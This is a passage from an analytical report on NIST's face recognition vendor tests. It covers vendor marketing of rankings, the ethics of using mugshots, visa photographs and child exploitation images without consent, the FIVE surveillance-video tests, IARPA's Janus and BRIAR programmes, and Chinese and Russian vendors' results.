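NIST publishes separate figures for different kinds of photograph, which gives companies many ways to report a good result. On August 13, 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in most search scenarios, including all those with mugshots and the largest gallery, which holds 12 million people. A year earlier it had been in the top ten across the mugshot and visa collections, according to Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE evaluations see strong showing from Idemia on mugshots*.

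IDEMIA also said that it had cut errors in matching border photographs to visa photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but it did not give the error rates. A 40% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 6%, or 400 fewer errors per 10,000 travellers, or a fall from 0.2% to 0.12%, which is eight fewer. The company told customers that its low and even rate of false positives meant they could be confident of complying with the world's most demanding AI regulations. NIST's test measures error rates, but a buyer's legal duties depend on much else. The text of the announcement lacks the notice about endorsement that NIST required in its 2021 agreement.

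Other companies advertise their rank within narrower categories. ROC (2025) called its product the leading American-made one for border checks and very large investigative searches. Biometric Update's *ROC biometrics post 'best in the West' accuracy on latest NIST FRTE* reported that the company had claimed second place in average error among Western providers earlier that year. In July 2025, the Slovak company Innovatrics announced that it ranked in the global top ten and highlighted its results with webcam and border photographs.

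A vendor can get good publicity from a low rank if its previous rank was lower. In January 2026 a new algorithm from the American company Entrust ranked 178th at matching visa and border photographs, and Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* led with the rise from 289th. The headline was fair, since the algorithm had become more accurate, but a buyer who read only the headline would not know that 177 others had done better.

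### How little a rank can mean

The verification table lists companies' errors on seven sets of photographs, and NIST sorts it by one set unless the reader chooses another. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, presented at a conference in April 2025, Klare (2025) complained that most people seemed to treat this default order as the official ranking. The default order was based on errors in matching visa and border photographs. Only two companies were in the top ten on all seven sets, and one of them was fifth in the table despite having the second-lowest average error.

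Brendan Klare works for ROC, which competes in the test, so he has an interest in how NIST sorts the table, but his complaint is easy to check against other results. In July 2025 the Kazakh company QazSmartVision led several categories, while a new entry from Viante took first place for faces turned at least 45 degrees, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the leaders still differed from one benchmark to another in September 2026. In the airport simulation, changing only the size of the gallery changed the order. VisionLabs came first with 420 people and third with 42,000, and CloudWalk moved from fourth to first.

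It makes sense for each buyer to look at the set closest to its own photographs, if there is one, rather than at an average over the seven sets. A passport office has little use for software that excels at recognising turned heads, but the police may need it. Klare pointed out that NIST had no continuing test for comparing a selfie with the picture on an identity card, although banks and US agencies, including the tax service, were buying software to do it.

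Small differences in accuracy also decide the rankings. When the airport simulation used several photographs of each traveller, the top seven algorithms missed between 0.02% and 0.05% of people. First and seventh place differed by only three travellers in 10,000, and a dirty camera lens at the gate could easily make a larger difference.

On some sets of photographs, the best new algorithms are little better than older ones. Klare compared the ten best algorithms from the previous three years with the ten best older ones. Errors had barely changed for mugshots, but had fallen by a factor of about 1.5 for visa and border photographs and by more than three for heads turned more than 45 degrees. Face recognition was still improving quickly on difficult pictures, but the mugshot test had become too easy to show it.

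Some of the remaining errors may not be caused by the software. Klare asked whether the leading algorithms were all giving the "wrong" answer on the same pairs of photographs, in which case people might have labelled those pairs incorrectly. Grother has found a similar problem in searches of 12 million mugshots. Some high-scoring false matches are between twins or siblings, and others are between records of one person filed under two identities.

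A few such records can greatly increase a measured miss rate. Suppose NIST runs 100,000 searches for people supposedly absent from the gallery and allows 100 false alerts. If 150 of those people are in the gallery under another name, good software will give all 150 a high score. To keep to 100 alerts, NIST has to set the threshold above the scores of at least 50 of them. Those scores are similar to the scores of genuine matches, so some genuine matches also fall below the threshold and count as misses. Better software can't remove this error, so the test partly measures the quality of police records. In April 2025 Grother planned to restart the search test with three new collections of photographs.

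Klare thought the results were good for buyers because dozens of companies now offered top-tier accuracy, so agencies could choose on cost, customer support, hardware and trustworthiness. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, likewise reported in August 2026 that the gaps in accuracy were narrowing. In 2018, by contrast, Grother and colleagues found that the choice of developer made an enormous difference and that the technology was not yet a commodity. A product's rank was therefore very useful to buyers in 2018, but it is now much less useful for choosing among the leading products. Companies still eagerly advertise their ranks.

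### A higher bar for entry

A newcomer can still rise quickly. Singal (2026), in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*, reported that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose sharply in the search table in September 2026 after a strong debut in verification. A buyer could learn from the table that the algorithm was accurate, but not who owned the company or whether it could support a police force for ten years.

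The following month NIST tightened its accuracy rule for entering the search test. *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reported on October 15 that new participants must meet minimum standards of accuracy in verification. NIST had required developers to show high verification accuracy before entering since at least 2019.

Requiring software to meet an accuracy standard in the verification test before it enters the search test makes good practical sense. Searching galleries of millions takes a lot of computing, and software that can't reliably compare two photographs is unlikely to find one face among 12 million. Poor performers will still have public scores in the verification table. But a company that gets into the search test can now tell customers that it met a NIST accuracy standard, and buyers may mistake that for certification,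 which NIST says it does not give.

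## The photographs used in the tests

NIST gets most of its mugshots, visa photographs and border photographs from other government agencies. No agency appears to have asked the people pictured for permission to use their faces to test software.

### Why volunteers are not enough

A face recognition test needs at least two photographs of each person, taken at different times, and a reliable record that they show the same person. It also needs many people. By the rule of three, if software makes no false matches in n independent comparisons, a tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Showing that a false match rate is below one in a million therefore takes at least three million comparisons. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) points out that it takes more in practice, because testers reuse photographs and the comparisons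 aren't independent.

One picture of each of FERET's 1,199 people gives about 718,000 pairs of different people, so even a test with no false matches would show only that the false match rate was below about 1 in 240,000. Measuring how well software searches 12 million people requires photographs of 12 million people.

Police and border agencies routinely collect pictures suitable for these tests. They photograph many of the same people again at a later arrest or on a later trip, and the pictures have the lighting, blur and ageing that the software will have to handle. In 2002, when NIST explained its plan for the testing required by the Patriot Act, it said it would test a biometric technology only if it had large databases of realistic samples. It got them from the State and Justice Departments.

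### Where the pictures come from

The table lists the main collections in use in 2019. The sizes for visa and exploitation images are orders of magnitude.

| Photographs | Supplier | Size | How people came to be in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | FBI | 26.6 million images of 12.3 million people | Police booked them between 2002 and 2017 |
| Webcam and side-view pictures | Same police records | 3.4 million images | As above |
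| Visa photographs | State Department | 100,000 images in the verification test | They applied for a visa, from more than 100 countries |
| Child exploitation images | Department of Homeland Security, which keeps them | 10,000 images of 1,000 children | Someone photographed them, often during abuse |
| Press and amateur photographs | Various photographers | 2.5 million images | They were in front of a camera |

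*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) gives the sizes of the search collections. NIST also has portraits from immigration interviews and pictures of travellers entering the country. For a study of race, sex and age, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) combined these with mugshots and visa photographs, for a total of 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The visa photographs include some of infants (NIST, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3 Annex 3*, 2019). NIST (2021) later added pictures from airport immigration lanes and traveller kiosks.

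Grother and colleagues write that the four collections in the 2019 study came from "authorized travel, immigration or law enforcement processes". Those processes allowed the government to take the pictures, but whether it should use them to test companies' software is a separate question.

### Names removed, faces kept

In 2015 the Michigan State Police agreed to give NIST face and tattoo photographs from a statewide database. In *Determination for ITL Project #ITL-0012*, Romine (2015), the head of NIST's information technology laboratory, told the scientist in charge that NIST's human subjects office did not consider the project to be human subjects research.

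NIST did not need the subjects' consent, or an ethics board's permission to do without it, because the US rules on human-subjects research cover only living people whom a researcher can readily identify. The police replaced each name with a code and kept the key. They passed on each picture with its date and the person's year of birth, sex and race.

Faces are hard to make anonymous, especially in a laboratory that has face recognition software, so NIST forbids staff to try to identify anyone in the photographs. Staff who happen to recognise somebody must tell a supervisor without saying who it is. The privacy of the people photographed depends mainly on the laboratory's security. Staff need a badge and a PIN to get in, video cameras record them, cleaners have no key, and the computers have no email or internet access.

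The agreement that laboratory users sign warns of serious harm if the data leaks. Its examples are all harms to NIST: damage to its reputation, loss of customers' trust, loss of confidence in the data and loss of outside funding.

NIST's lawyers reviewed the transfer agreement with Michigan. Craig Watson, who managed NIST's image group, said in Scientific American's *How NIST Tested Facial Recognition Algorithms for Racial Bias* that the 2019 data went through legal, privacy and human subjects reviews before NIST received it. But the agency supplying the records decides whether it has the legal authority to share them, and that same agency may want the test results.

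### The criticism of 2019

In March 2019 the researchers Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont criticised these practices in the online magazine Slate, using public documents and material from freedom of information requests. Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* reported their finding that the test used pictures of exploited children, visa applicants from Mexico and elsewhere, travellers boarding aircraft, and people who had been arrested, some of whom had since died. The researchers said none of these people had consented.

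They also examined the Multiple Encounter Dataset, a set of FBI mugshots that NIST lets people download. Black people appeared in 47.5% of the photographs but made up 12.6% of the US population. NIST's secret mugshot collection is less skewed but still differs greatly from the population. According to NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3 Annex 1* (2019), about 27% of the people in it, and 33% of the photographs, are labeled "Black". The share of photographs is higher partly because the collection has an average of 2.9 pictures of each Black man and 2.1 of each white man.

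NIST's spokeswoman, Jennifer Huergo, replied that other agencies had collected the data "per their respective missions" and that NIST had followed human subjects review and the applicable regulations. She said the exploitation images had stayed at the Department of Homeland Security and had never gone to NIST.

The researchers called this kind of answer "a deflection from conversations about data ethics" in a passage quoted in *Well this is Bleeping Creepy* (2019), a discussion on the website MetaFilter. They wanted ethicists and advocates for immigrants and children to write the rules.

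NIST's own reports confirm most of the facts in the article, but some of its framing was misleading. The opening, reproduced in beSpacific's *Government Is Using Most Vulnerable People to Test Facial Recognition Software*, described NIST as responsible for regulating the industry, but NIST is not a regulator. The article also called the exploitation project a data set for testing by developers, which could suggest that companies had the pictures. A MetaFilter reader pointed out that the testing was offline.

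Still, NIST's reply didn't answer the main complaint, because in the Michigan case, at least, following the human subjects rules meant deciding that they did not apply.

### A test on images of abused children

Police who seize a hard drive in a child abuse case may have to go through a huge number of pictures. They want to know whether they have already identified any of the children or suspects, and which pictures show the same person. *CHEXIA-FACE Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2016) describes a test, sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security, of software for this work.

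Developers could enter software for four tasks: finding faces, comparing two faces, searching a gallery, and sorting pictures into one group per person. NIST planned three rounds in 2016, with private score cards after the first two to help companies improve. Because the work was new and difficult, a company could ask NIST to leave its name off the results of those two rounds.

The pictures came from media seized in criminal investigations. Some were ordinary family photographs, but most showed coercion, abuse or sexual activity, and many of the children pictured were under ten. The children rarely faced the camera, and hair, objects or other people often hid part of the face.

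Under the plan, only NIST employees would run the software, and only on NIST machines. This fits Huergo's later statement if NIST staff took their machines to a Homeland Security site, but neither the plan nor her statement explains the arrangement.

NIST later added exploitation images to its ongoing verification test. In June 2019, the Chinese company Megvii had the most accurate algorithm on these images. The table shows how the same algorithm did on other photographs.

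| Photographs | False match rate allowed | Genuine pairs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | 0.01% | 0.36% |
| Press-style | 0.01% | 6.9% |
| Child exploitation | 1% | 30.1% |

The algorithm missed about 80 times as many genuine pairs on exploitation images as on visa photographs, even with a false match rate 100 times higher. A false match rate of 1% is very loose for searching. If comparisons are independent, each search of a gallery of 1,000 known victims would return ten wrong children on average.

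I think these results strongly justify the test. An investigator who relied on the visa score would have believed that the software almost never missed a child, and the score on press-style pictures would have been misleading too. Photographs of volunteers could not have replaced the real images. The children in those images also clearly stand to benefit if the police find them.

The evidence that the test helped any of them is much weaker. The Federation of American Scientists notes that child-protection organisations have used face recognition to locate missing children, and DHS, DOJ and OSTP's *Biometric Technology Report* (2024) calls biometrics a powerful means of doing so. These are reasons to want accurate software, but they don't show that NIST's test improved it.

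NIST also ranked companies publicly on these images. In September 2019, Biometric Update's *Yitu and VisionLabs impress in latest NIST facial recognition test results* listed Ever AI as first on the exploitation set, alongside the companies that won on visa photographs and mugshots. A ranking may encourage companies to work on a neglected problem, but it also lets them advertise a result obtained from pictures of abused children. NIST could have published the error rates without the companies' names.

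### Special Database 18

For decades NIST also gave a much older set of mugshots to any "qualified researcher" who asked for it. The set, Special Database 18, contains 3,248 undated black-and-white photographs of 1,573 people, with each person's sex and age. The FBI gave the pictures to NIST in the 1990s for research on identifying mugshots.

In *Special Database 18*, published by The Markup in 2023, the journalist Keegan reported that 175 of the people in his copy of the database were minors when police photographed them. Ten were under 15 and two were 12.

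After Keegan asked about the children, NIST stopped distributing the collection and began reviewing it to remove the children's pictures. It also began telling researchers with copies to delete those pictures. Its spokesman, Richard Press, said the FBI had confirmed that everyone in the collection was dead and had a criminal record. He referred Keegan to the FBI for the meaning of "criminal records", so it remained unclear whether all of them had convictions or some had only arrests. As far as NIST knew, nobody had told the families, and no family had asked for a picture to be removed.

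The deaths matter legally because the US rules on research with human subjects protect only living people. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs the campaign group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told Keegan that using the pictures could still harm a dead person's family and legacy.

It could also harm living people, depending on what researchers do with the pictures. One study used the collection to try to infer "criminal tendency" from faces. The publisher retracted it because the researchers had not sought approval from their ethics committee, but the idea itself was also flawed. Sarah Lageson, who studies criminal records at Rutgers University, told Keegan that mugshots basically reflect whom a police officer has decided to arrest. Software trained on them might learn to recognize people who have been arrested, or merely police photographs.

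NIST can prevent this kind of misuse of its secret collections because researchers never get a copy. Once it has given pictures away, it can order people to delete them but can't easily check that they have.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the photographs. Keegan discovered the children because he could get the data, but no journalist can sort the 12.3 million people in the secret mugshot collection by age. Outsiders have to trust the statement by Grother and colleagues that the mugshots in the verification test show only adults. An independent auditor with access to the laboratory could check such claims without taking any pictures away.

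### Whether a useful test justifies the pictures

Even people who accept that the tests are useful may object to using faces without permission. Asking for permission would not solve the problem, because people under arrest can't refuse a mugshot and a visa applicant may sign almost anything to get a visa. Biometric Update's *DHS biometrics collected from migrant kids could solve FRT training dataset shortfalls* describes a similar dispute over migrant children at the Mexican border, in which rights groups argued that children under such pressure could not consent.

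If free consent is essential, NIST can use only volunteers. That restriction would do some harm to the people it is meant to protect. A mugshot search that returns the wrong person always returns someone in the gallery, so people with mugshots have the most to lose from software whose errors nobody has measured.

They may also have the most to lose from software that works. For example, police might arrest a man once, at 19, and never charge him. NIST uses his photograph to find the best software for searching mugshots, and police may then use that software to search for him. If police would have used face recognition anyway, he probably gains from the test, because better software is less likely to mistake him for someone else, but he may be worse off if good test results persuaded them to start.

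Medical researchers face a milder version of this problem when they study old patient records. An ethics board can let them proceed without consent if the risk to patients is small and asking everyone is impractical. NIST's secret collections come close to meeting those two conditions, and I think the exploitation test has the strongest case for going without consent, since it had no substitute and the children stood to benefit. Special Database 18 has the weakest case, because NIST could not control what researchers did with the pictures, and a few thousand old photographs are a poor guide to how modern software performs.

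A medical ethics board is supposed to be independent of the people who want the study done. The Department of Homeland Security supplied the exploitation images, sponsored the test and wanted software for its own investigations. An outside board could review such projects, and the government could at least tell people what it does with their photographs, which for visa applicants would take one sentence on the form.

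## Testing recognition of people who do not know they are filmed

Most of the photographs described so far show people who had stopped and faced a camera. Surveillance cameras film people who are walking, talking or looking at their phones, and who may not know the camera is there. NIST has run two large tests of how well companies' software recognises such people, both called the Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE). The best software submitted for the first test, in 2015, missed about one in three listed people in a busy concourse. The best submitted for the second, in 2024, missed one in 20.

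### The first video test

The Department of Homeland Security helped pay for the first test. NIST's *Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* lists the uses the department had in mind, including screening crowds at an airport and searching footage from a crime scene. Sixteen companies submitted 36 algorithms, and NIST ran them on 109 hours of video.

*Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* (Grother, Quinn and Ngan, 2017) described seven sets of video. The scenes included a boarding gate, a mock-up of the passage onto an aircraft, a luggage rack, a sports arena, a transport terminal concourse, and television footage of celebrities. In the concourse, people whose photographs were in the gallery, whom NIST calls actors, walked among passers-by under ceiling cameras. The actors did not have to look at the cameras. Most galleries held 480, 4,800 or 48,000 people.

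Before software can compare a face in a video, it has to find the face and follow it from frame to frame as the person turns, becomes blurred or passes behind someone taller. On the same concourse footage, which ran for more than 20 hours, the algorithms reported from 8 to 150 faces a minute, while the more accurate ones mostly reported 10 to 15.

### Counting errors in a video

Suppose a woman on a watchlist walks behind a pillar, and the software loses track of her, treats her as three different people and searches the gallery three times. According to *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025), NIST counts her as found if any of those searches returns her at or above the threshold. This suits surveillance, since an operator needs only one correct alert to stop her.

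The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is harder to calculate because it requires a count of the unlisted people who walked past the camera, and in 2015 nobody had one. NIST therefore searched for people known to be absent from the gallery and reported the total number of false alarms. In 2024, NIST knew how many people were in each clip of its new footage, so it could calculate the rate, counting a person who set off several false alarms only once.

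### What the first test found

NIST reported in 2017 that even the more accurate algorithms recognised people from about 60% to more than 99% of the time, depending on the scene. NEC's algorithm, the best in most scenes, found the right person 99% of the time at the boarding gate and 58% of the time in the television footage, where the celebrities often had their heads turned.

Both of those scores came from small galleries with no threshold, so they are a poor guide to accuracy when scanning a crowd. The table shows how the same algorithm performed in the concourse as the gallery grew.

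| People in gallery | Missed, no threshold | Missed, threshold allowing ten false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 14% | 20% |
| 4,800 | 16% | 21% |
| 48,000 | 26% | 35% |

The last column is closer to live surveillance and has a strict limit of ten false alarms in about 20 hours. That is roughly one every two hours, from footage in which the algorithm reported more than 17,000 faces.

A police force that bought the wrong product could miss far more people. With professional ceiling cameras, some experienced companies' algorithms missed more than 90%. The camera's position also mattered, much more for some products than for others. In a queue at the sports arena, raising the camera from six feet to eight increased the miss rate of 3M Cogent's algorithm from 43% to 63%, but NEC's only from 13% to 15%.

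Grother and colleagues advised operators, among other things, to keep galleries small, test in the field and employ people to check each alert. They also gave a reason not to use the technology where listed people rarely walk past. The reviewers get bored, and the system has little to offer unless missing one of those people would be disastrous.

The test left out people who were trying to hide. A hat, a mask or a lowered head can defeat face recognition, but Grother and colleagues pointed out that people have to know where the cameras are or keep hiding all the time. A bank robber expects cameras and can cover his face for five minutes, but someone walking to a political meeting is less likely to take precautions, especially against a camera several hundred metres away.

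### The same footage nine years later

In 2024, NIST ran 31 new algorithms from 11 developers on the old footage and on new video. The table compares the best result from each test.

| Scene | People in gallery | False alarms allowed | Missed, best of 2015 | Missed, best of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
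| Video journalism | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |
| Luggage rack | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |

Because the videos were the same, the improvement came from the software. Webcams had filmed the luggage footage at an awkward angle. In 2017 Grother and colleagues treated it as typical of banks and convenience stores, where owners had installed cameras to record people without planning for face recognition. The best 2015 algorithm missed nearly half the people in the footage. By 2024 the best miss rate rounded to zero, so an owner with similar cameras might be able to add face recognition without replacing them.

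The concourse result also makes scanning crowds look more practical. If the 17,000 faces that NEC's algorithm reported in 2015 had all belonged to different people, ten false alarms would have meant an FPIR of about 0.06%. The true figure was probably higher, since the algorithm must have reported some people more than once. Even so, a crowd scan starts to become practical at roughly this rate, and the test's gallery was far longer than a police watchlist of a few hundred names.

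The scenes are hard to compare because NIST allowed different numbers of false alarms. It allowed one per hour of footage in the public space but more than eight per hour in the video journalism. The video journalism was the hardest scene even with this much looser limit.

There are several reasons to be careful with the 2024 figures:

- The concourse and the arena each had only 50 actors, so a few people with unusually easy or difficult faces could noticeably change the result.
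- The best algorithm in one scene may not be the best in another, and a buyer usually gets only one.
- NIST allowed up to 1.5 seconds of processing per person for each frame on a single processor core. Software that used all of that time would need far more computing power to keep up with a live camera.

The test may also underestimate what was possible in 2024, because the 11 developers did not include CloudWalk and VisionLabs, which had led the airport simulation in 2021.

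### Masts, drones and long lenses

The first FIVE excluded drones, but the second included cameras on drones and poles, and others up to a kilometre away. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, partly funded the second test, according to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024).

Over long distances, moving air of different temperatures distorts the picture, like the shimmer above a hot road. Hom and colleagues reported results for long-lens cameras with a gallery of 48,000 people and an FPIR of 1%. Recognition was possible at 300 metres even through heavy turbulence, but accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond. The people in this part of the test were cooperating, so the results are weak evidence of how well the same cameras would recognise somebody hurrying past.

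NIST also used footage taken from poles and drones, looking down at people who were standing or walking. The test had two galleries, with an average of 559 people in each. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) reports some of NIST's results at an FPIR of 1%. Two leading commercial systems missed 53% and 66% of people. Liu and colleagues' own system, which IARPA funded, missed 32%.

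These results are much too poor for scanning a large crowd. With an FPIR of 1% and a miss rate of 32%, a scan of 50,000 people, ten of them on the watchlist, would give about 500 false alerts and seven true ones. But a drone watching groups of 20 people cross a remote stretch of border, none of them on the watchlist, would give on average one false alert for every five groups, which a patrol could probably handle. IARPA's *BRIAR* (2025) names border security and the protection of military forces among the intended uses of this research.

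### Janus and BRIAR

IARPA has run two programmes to make this kind of recognition work. The first, Janus, was meant to greatly improve face recognition in ordinary photographs and videos of people who had not posed for identification. IARPA's *Janus* lists four main contractors, including the University of Maryland and SRI International.

Janus needed a way to measure progress. *Pushing the Frontiers* (Klare, 2015), which Grother co-authored, introduced its first benchmark and argued that researchers needed large labelled collections that resembled the pictures they wanted to recognise. NIST ran three public challenges based on Janus collections and said their main purpose was to drive research and development, rather than to measure accuracy for its own sake. The third collection contained 138,000 face images and 11,000 face videos. NIST stopped distributing all three collections in March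 2023.

IARPA later wrote that Janus had driven many recent advances, although it was judging its own programme. Grother and colleagues had attributed the surge in research to new neural networks and the huge supply of face photographs on the internet. Both would have improved the software without Janus, so it is hard to tell how much the programme added.

The second programme, Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR), began in November 2021 and was due to last four years. Its goal was to identify people from up to 1,000 metres away, or at a steep downward angle from a drone or watchtower. At 1,000 metres a face is only about 20 pixels wide, whereas the visa photographs in the 2002 vendor test averaged 75 pixels between the eyes. BRIAR therefore also uses body shape and gait.

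IARPA's 2020 call for proposals, *Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR) Program*, set target error rates for each of three phases. The research contracts used meeting these targets as a performance indicator. IARPA chose targets that were difficult but achievable, measurable with the planned data, and useful to government agencies.

The teams would receive new video about every six months. They would also get most of the test clips, which they could use to study their errors but not to train their software. Each team would see the others' results. NIST, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and an Army laboratory supported the testing. IARPA expected about four teams in the first phase, three in the second and two in the third, and two remained by June 2025.

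This gives a test much more influence over development than a public ranking has. A company that does badly in NIST's ordinary tests can ignore the result or sell to customers who don't care about it. A BRIAR team knew in advance which errors it had to reduce and regularly learned how far it was from its targets.

*Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (Aykac, Brogan and colleagues, 2024) explains that Oak Ridge included drone footage in its tests to guide later research, before drones became a main focus of the programme.

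Liu and colleagues' team, led by Michigan State University, was one of the two remaining. The table compares the results of its system, FarSight, with IARPA's original targets for systems that combine face, body and gait. All the figures are miss rates, so lower is better.

| Task | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target | Phase 3 target | FarSight, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 15% at an FMR of 1% | 15% at an FMR of 0.1% | 15% at an FMR of 0.01% | 16.9% at an FMR of 0.1% |
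| Right person not among the top 20 | 10% | 5% | 2% | 4.5% |
| Right person not returned above threshold | 50% at an FPIR of 1% | 20% at an FPIR of 1% | 20% at an FPIR of 0.3% | 44.9% at an FPIR of 1% |

The comparison is rough, because the galleries differ in size and IARPA said it might change the targets. The FarSight figures also come from clips in which a face was visible. Without a usable face, FarSight missed 69.3% of people in the last task. Still, it was good at giving an analyst a list of 20 candidates, but much further from its target when raising alerts by itself.

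There is some evidence that the targets changed how researchers built the software. In 2017, Grother and colleagues had complained that some developers seemed to be working on ranked lists of candidates and neglecting the strict thresholds that surveillance needs. BRIAR set a target for searches with a threshold, and Liu and colleagues developed a way to train software on simulated searches for people outside the gallery, which they said brought training into line with the test conditions. When they used it to train FarSight's gait recognition, misses fell only from 79.7% to 77.4%.

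Overall, FarSight's miss rate at an FPIR of 1% fell from 79.2% in its first version to 44.9%. The team also used outside face photographs and general-purpose vision models, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the programme.

The gait results may be too optimistic. FarSight put the right person among its top 20 candidates in 93.2% of searches using gait alone, compared with 80% using the face alone. But each volunteer took part on only one day, according to Aykac and colleagues. The volunteers changed clothes, but the videos could not capture how their gait might change with weight gain, injury or age. Before FERET, tests that used photographs from a single day had made face recognition look too easy, and single-day video could have the same effect on gait results.

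BRIAR also used volunteers, unlike NIST's tests with mugshots and visa photographs. Few suitable videos existed, so the programme had to make its own. This shows that researchers can get consent for an ambitious surveillance project, as long as they can manage with a small number of people. FarSight's BRIAR training data covered 3,194 people, and the galleries were also small.

### The request for a permanent test

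NIST planned to publish a full report on FIVE 2024 by early 2025. In April 2025, Hom and colleagues gave a new date of mid-2025. NIST's page for the test had no link to a report in May 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The public has only conference slides and the results that developers choose to publish. Developers received report cards in June, October and December 2024.

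Two days after Hom and colleagues presented, Klare asked at the same conference for FIVE to become one of NIST's ongoing tests, which he said would be "critically impactful". Scores on mugshots had levelled off, but he believed errors on difficult, unposed pictures were still falling exponentially. His company, ROC, had entered FIVE 2024 and would benefit from a permanent test.

Developers would get frequent results on footage they could not easily collect themselves. They could check whether a new version handled turned heads or views from high cameras better, and correct a mistake within months. They would also have more results to advertise. After the first FIVE, NEC announced that it had come first in a NIST test for the fourth consecutive time and would expand its global business with products such as video face recognition (Biometric Update, *NEC's video face recognition technology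 achieves top results in NIST testing*).

The public would get up-to-date figures. Until the 2025 slides appeared, a legislator checking how well software could pick people out of a crowd would have found the 2017 report. Its best miss rate for the concourse, with the largest gallery, was seven times the best rate in 2024. Anyone who opposed street surveillance mainly because it did not work would have been relying on badly outdated results.

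A yearly report of the best and typical error rates in each scene, measured with realistic watchlists and strict thresholds, would give legislators most of the information they need. A police force deciding whether to buy the technology could use it too. It would be less useful to developers than a permanent test, but the public doesn't need new figures every few months or a private report card for each company.

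## Chinese and Russian companies in the American test

In 2017, while the Janus programme was still running, IARPA held a public face recognition contest with cash prizes. A Chinese company and a Russian company won all the prizes. Companies from both countries have also done well in NIST's ordinary tests, and some of these companies supply police who use face recognition against minorities or protesters.

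### The 2017 prize contest

NIST's *Face Recognition Prize Challenge 2017* invited "a global audience" of developers to enter for free. The entry form, NIST's *The Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC 2017)* (2017), stated that IARPA's rules made certain organisations ineligible, but those rules evidently did not exclude every Chinese or Russian company. Sixteen developers entered, most of them from outside the United States, according to IARPA's programme manager, quoted in American Security Today.

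The contest used pictures of people who had not posed for identification. *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)* (Grother, Ngan and colleagues, 2017) reported the results.

| Prize | Task | Winner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | Search 691,282 portraits for a face from surveillance video | Yitu, China | Missed 20.4% at an FPIR of 0.1% |
| $20,000 | Compare two press photographs | NtechLab, Russia | Wrongly rejected 22% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 0.1% |
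| $5,000 | Search the same portraits fastest, with competitive accuracy | NtechLab, Russia | 0.59 milliseconds per search |

The largest prize was for the kind of search used for live watchlists. NIST ran 79,403 searches for people who were not in the gallery, so an FPIR of 0.1% allowed about 79 false alerts. NtechLab's algorithm ranked the right person first more often than Yitu's did, but many of those matches scored below the threshold. If IARPA had used the measure common in academic work, which ignores the threshold, NtechLab would have won all three prizes.

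Yitu's miss rate is not directly comparable with those in NIST's video tests, because NIST had already cut the faces out of the video. The software did not have to find people or follow them through a crowd.

NtechLab's fastest algorithm took about 360 milliseconds to turn a new face into a template, roughly 600 times as long as the search. It also needed almost 11 hours to organise the gallery before searching. A city that used it on street cameras would use most of its computing power to process new faces, even with a very long watchlist.

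IARPA paid $50,000 in prizes and learned how well some of the best foreign software could search surveillance images. The winners also got a good result in a contest run by US intelligence. Biometric Update's *Yitu Tech ranks first in ID accuracy at Face Recognition Prize Challenge* called Yitu's victory "an endorsement of Yitu's algorithms", but the official report carried NIST's usual no-endorsement notice.

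### Advertising an American score

In September 2017 Yitu was already advertising its results in NIST's continuing test. It announced that it had won first place in four categories and described the test as "the official guideline for U.S. government purchases" (Yitu Technology, 2017).

News outlets repeated this description. In November 2018, TechNode's *全球权威人脸识别竞赛成绩公布,中国人工智能算法继续领跑世界* (2018) used almost the same words as its own reporting. It reported that Yitu had placed first and second, SenseTime third and fourth, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology fifth. Megvii was eighth. China Daily's *Chinese AI teams win big in global facial recognition competition* (2018) called the test a global competition and said that Yitu had won the top prize for the third time in a row, although NIST's ongoing test has no prizes.

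Yitu's claim was exaggerated but had some basis, since the State Department cited NIST's test when it kept IDEMIA in June 2018. But the department had left Chinese software out of its comparison, so Yitu could not have won that contract however high it ranked.

Of the more than 60 entrants whose country Wired could determine in 2019, 19 were Russian or Chinese, according to Biometric Update's summary. A good result could have helped a company sell outside the United States. Yitu said that its customers asked about the test, and the South China Morning Post's *How the US plans to crack down on Chinese facial recognition tech* reported that businesses and policymakers referred to NIST's results when buying face recognition. The article also reported that dozens of countries, including Singapore, Thailand, Pakistan, Zimbabwe and Ecuador, had bought Chinese companies' products, for uses ranging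 from police body cameras to city-wide camera networks.

This makes it plausible that the scores helped Chinese companies sell abroad, but it doesn't show that any particular sale depended on a score. A foreign police tender that required a NIST rank, or a written justification like the State Department's, would be much better evidence.

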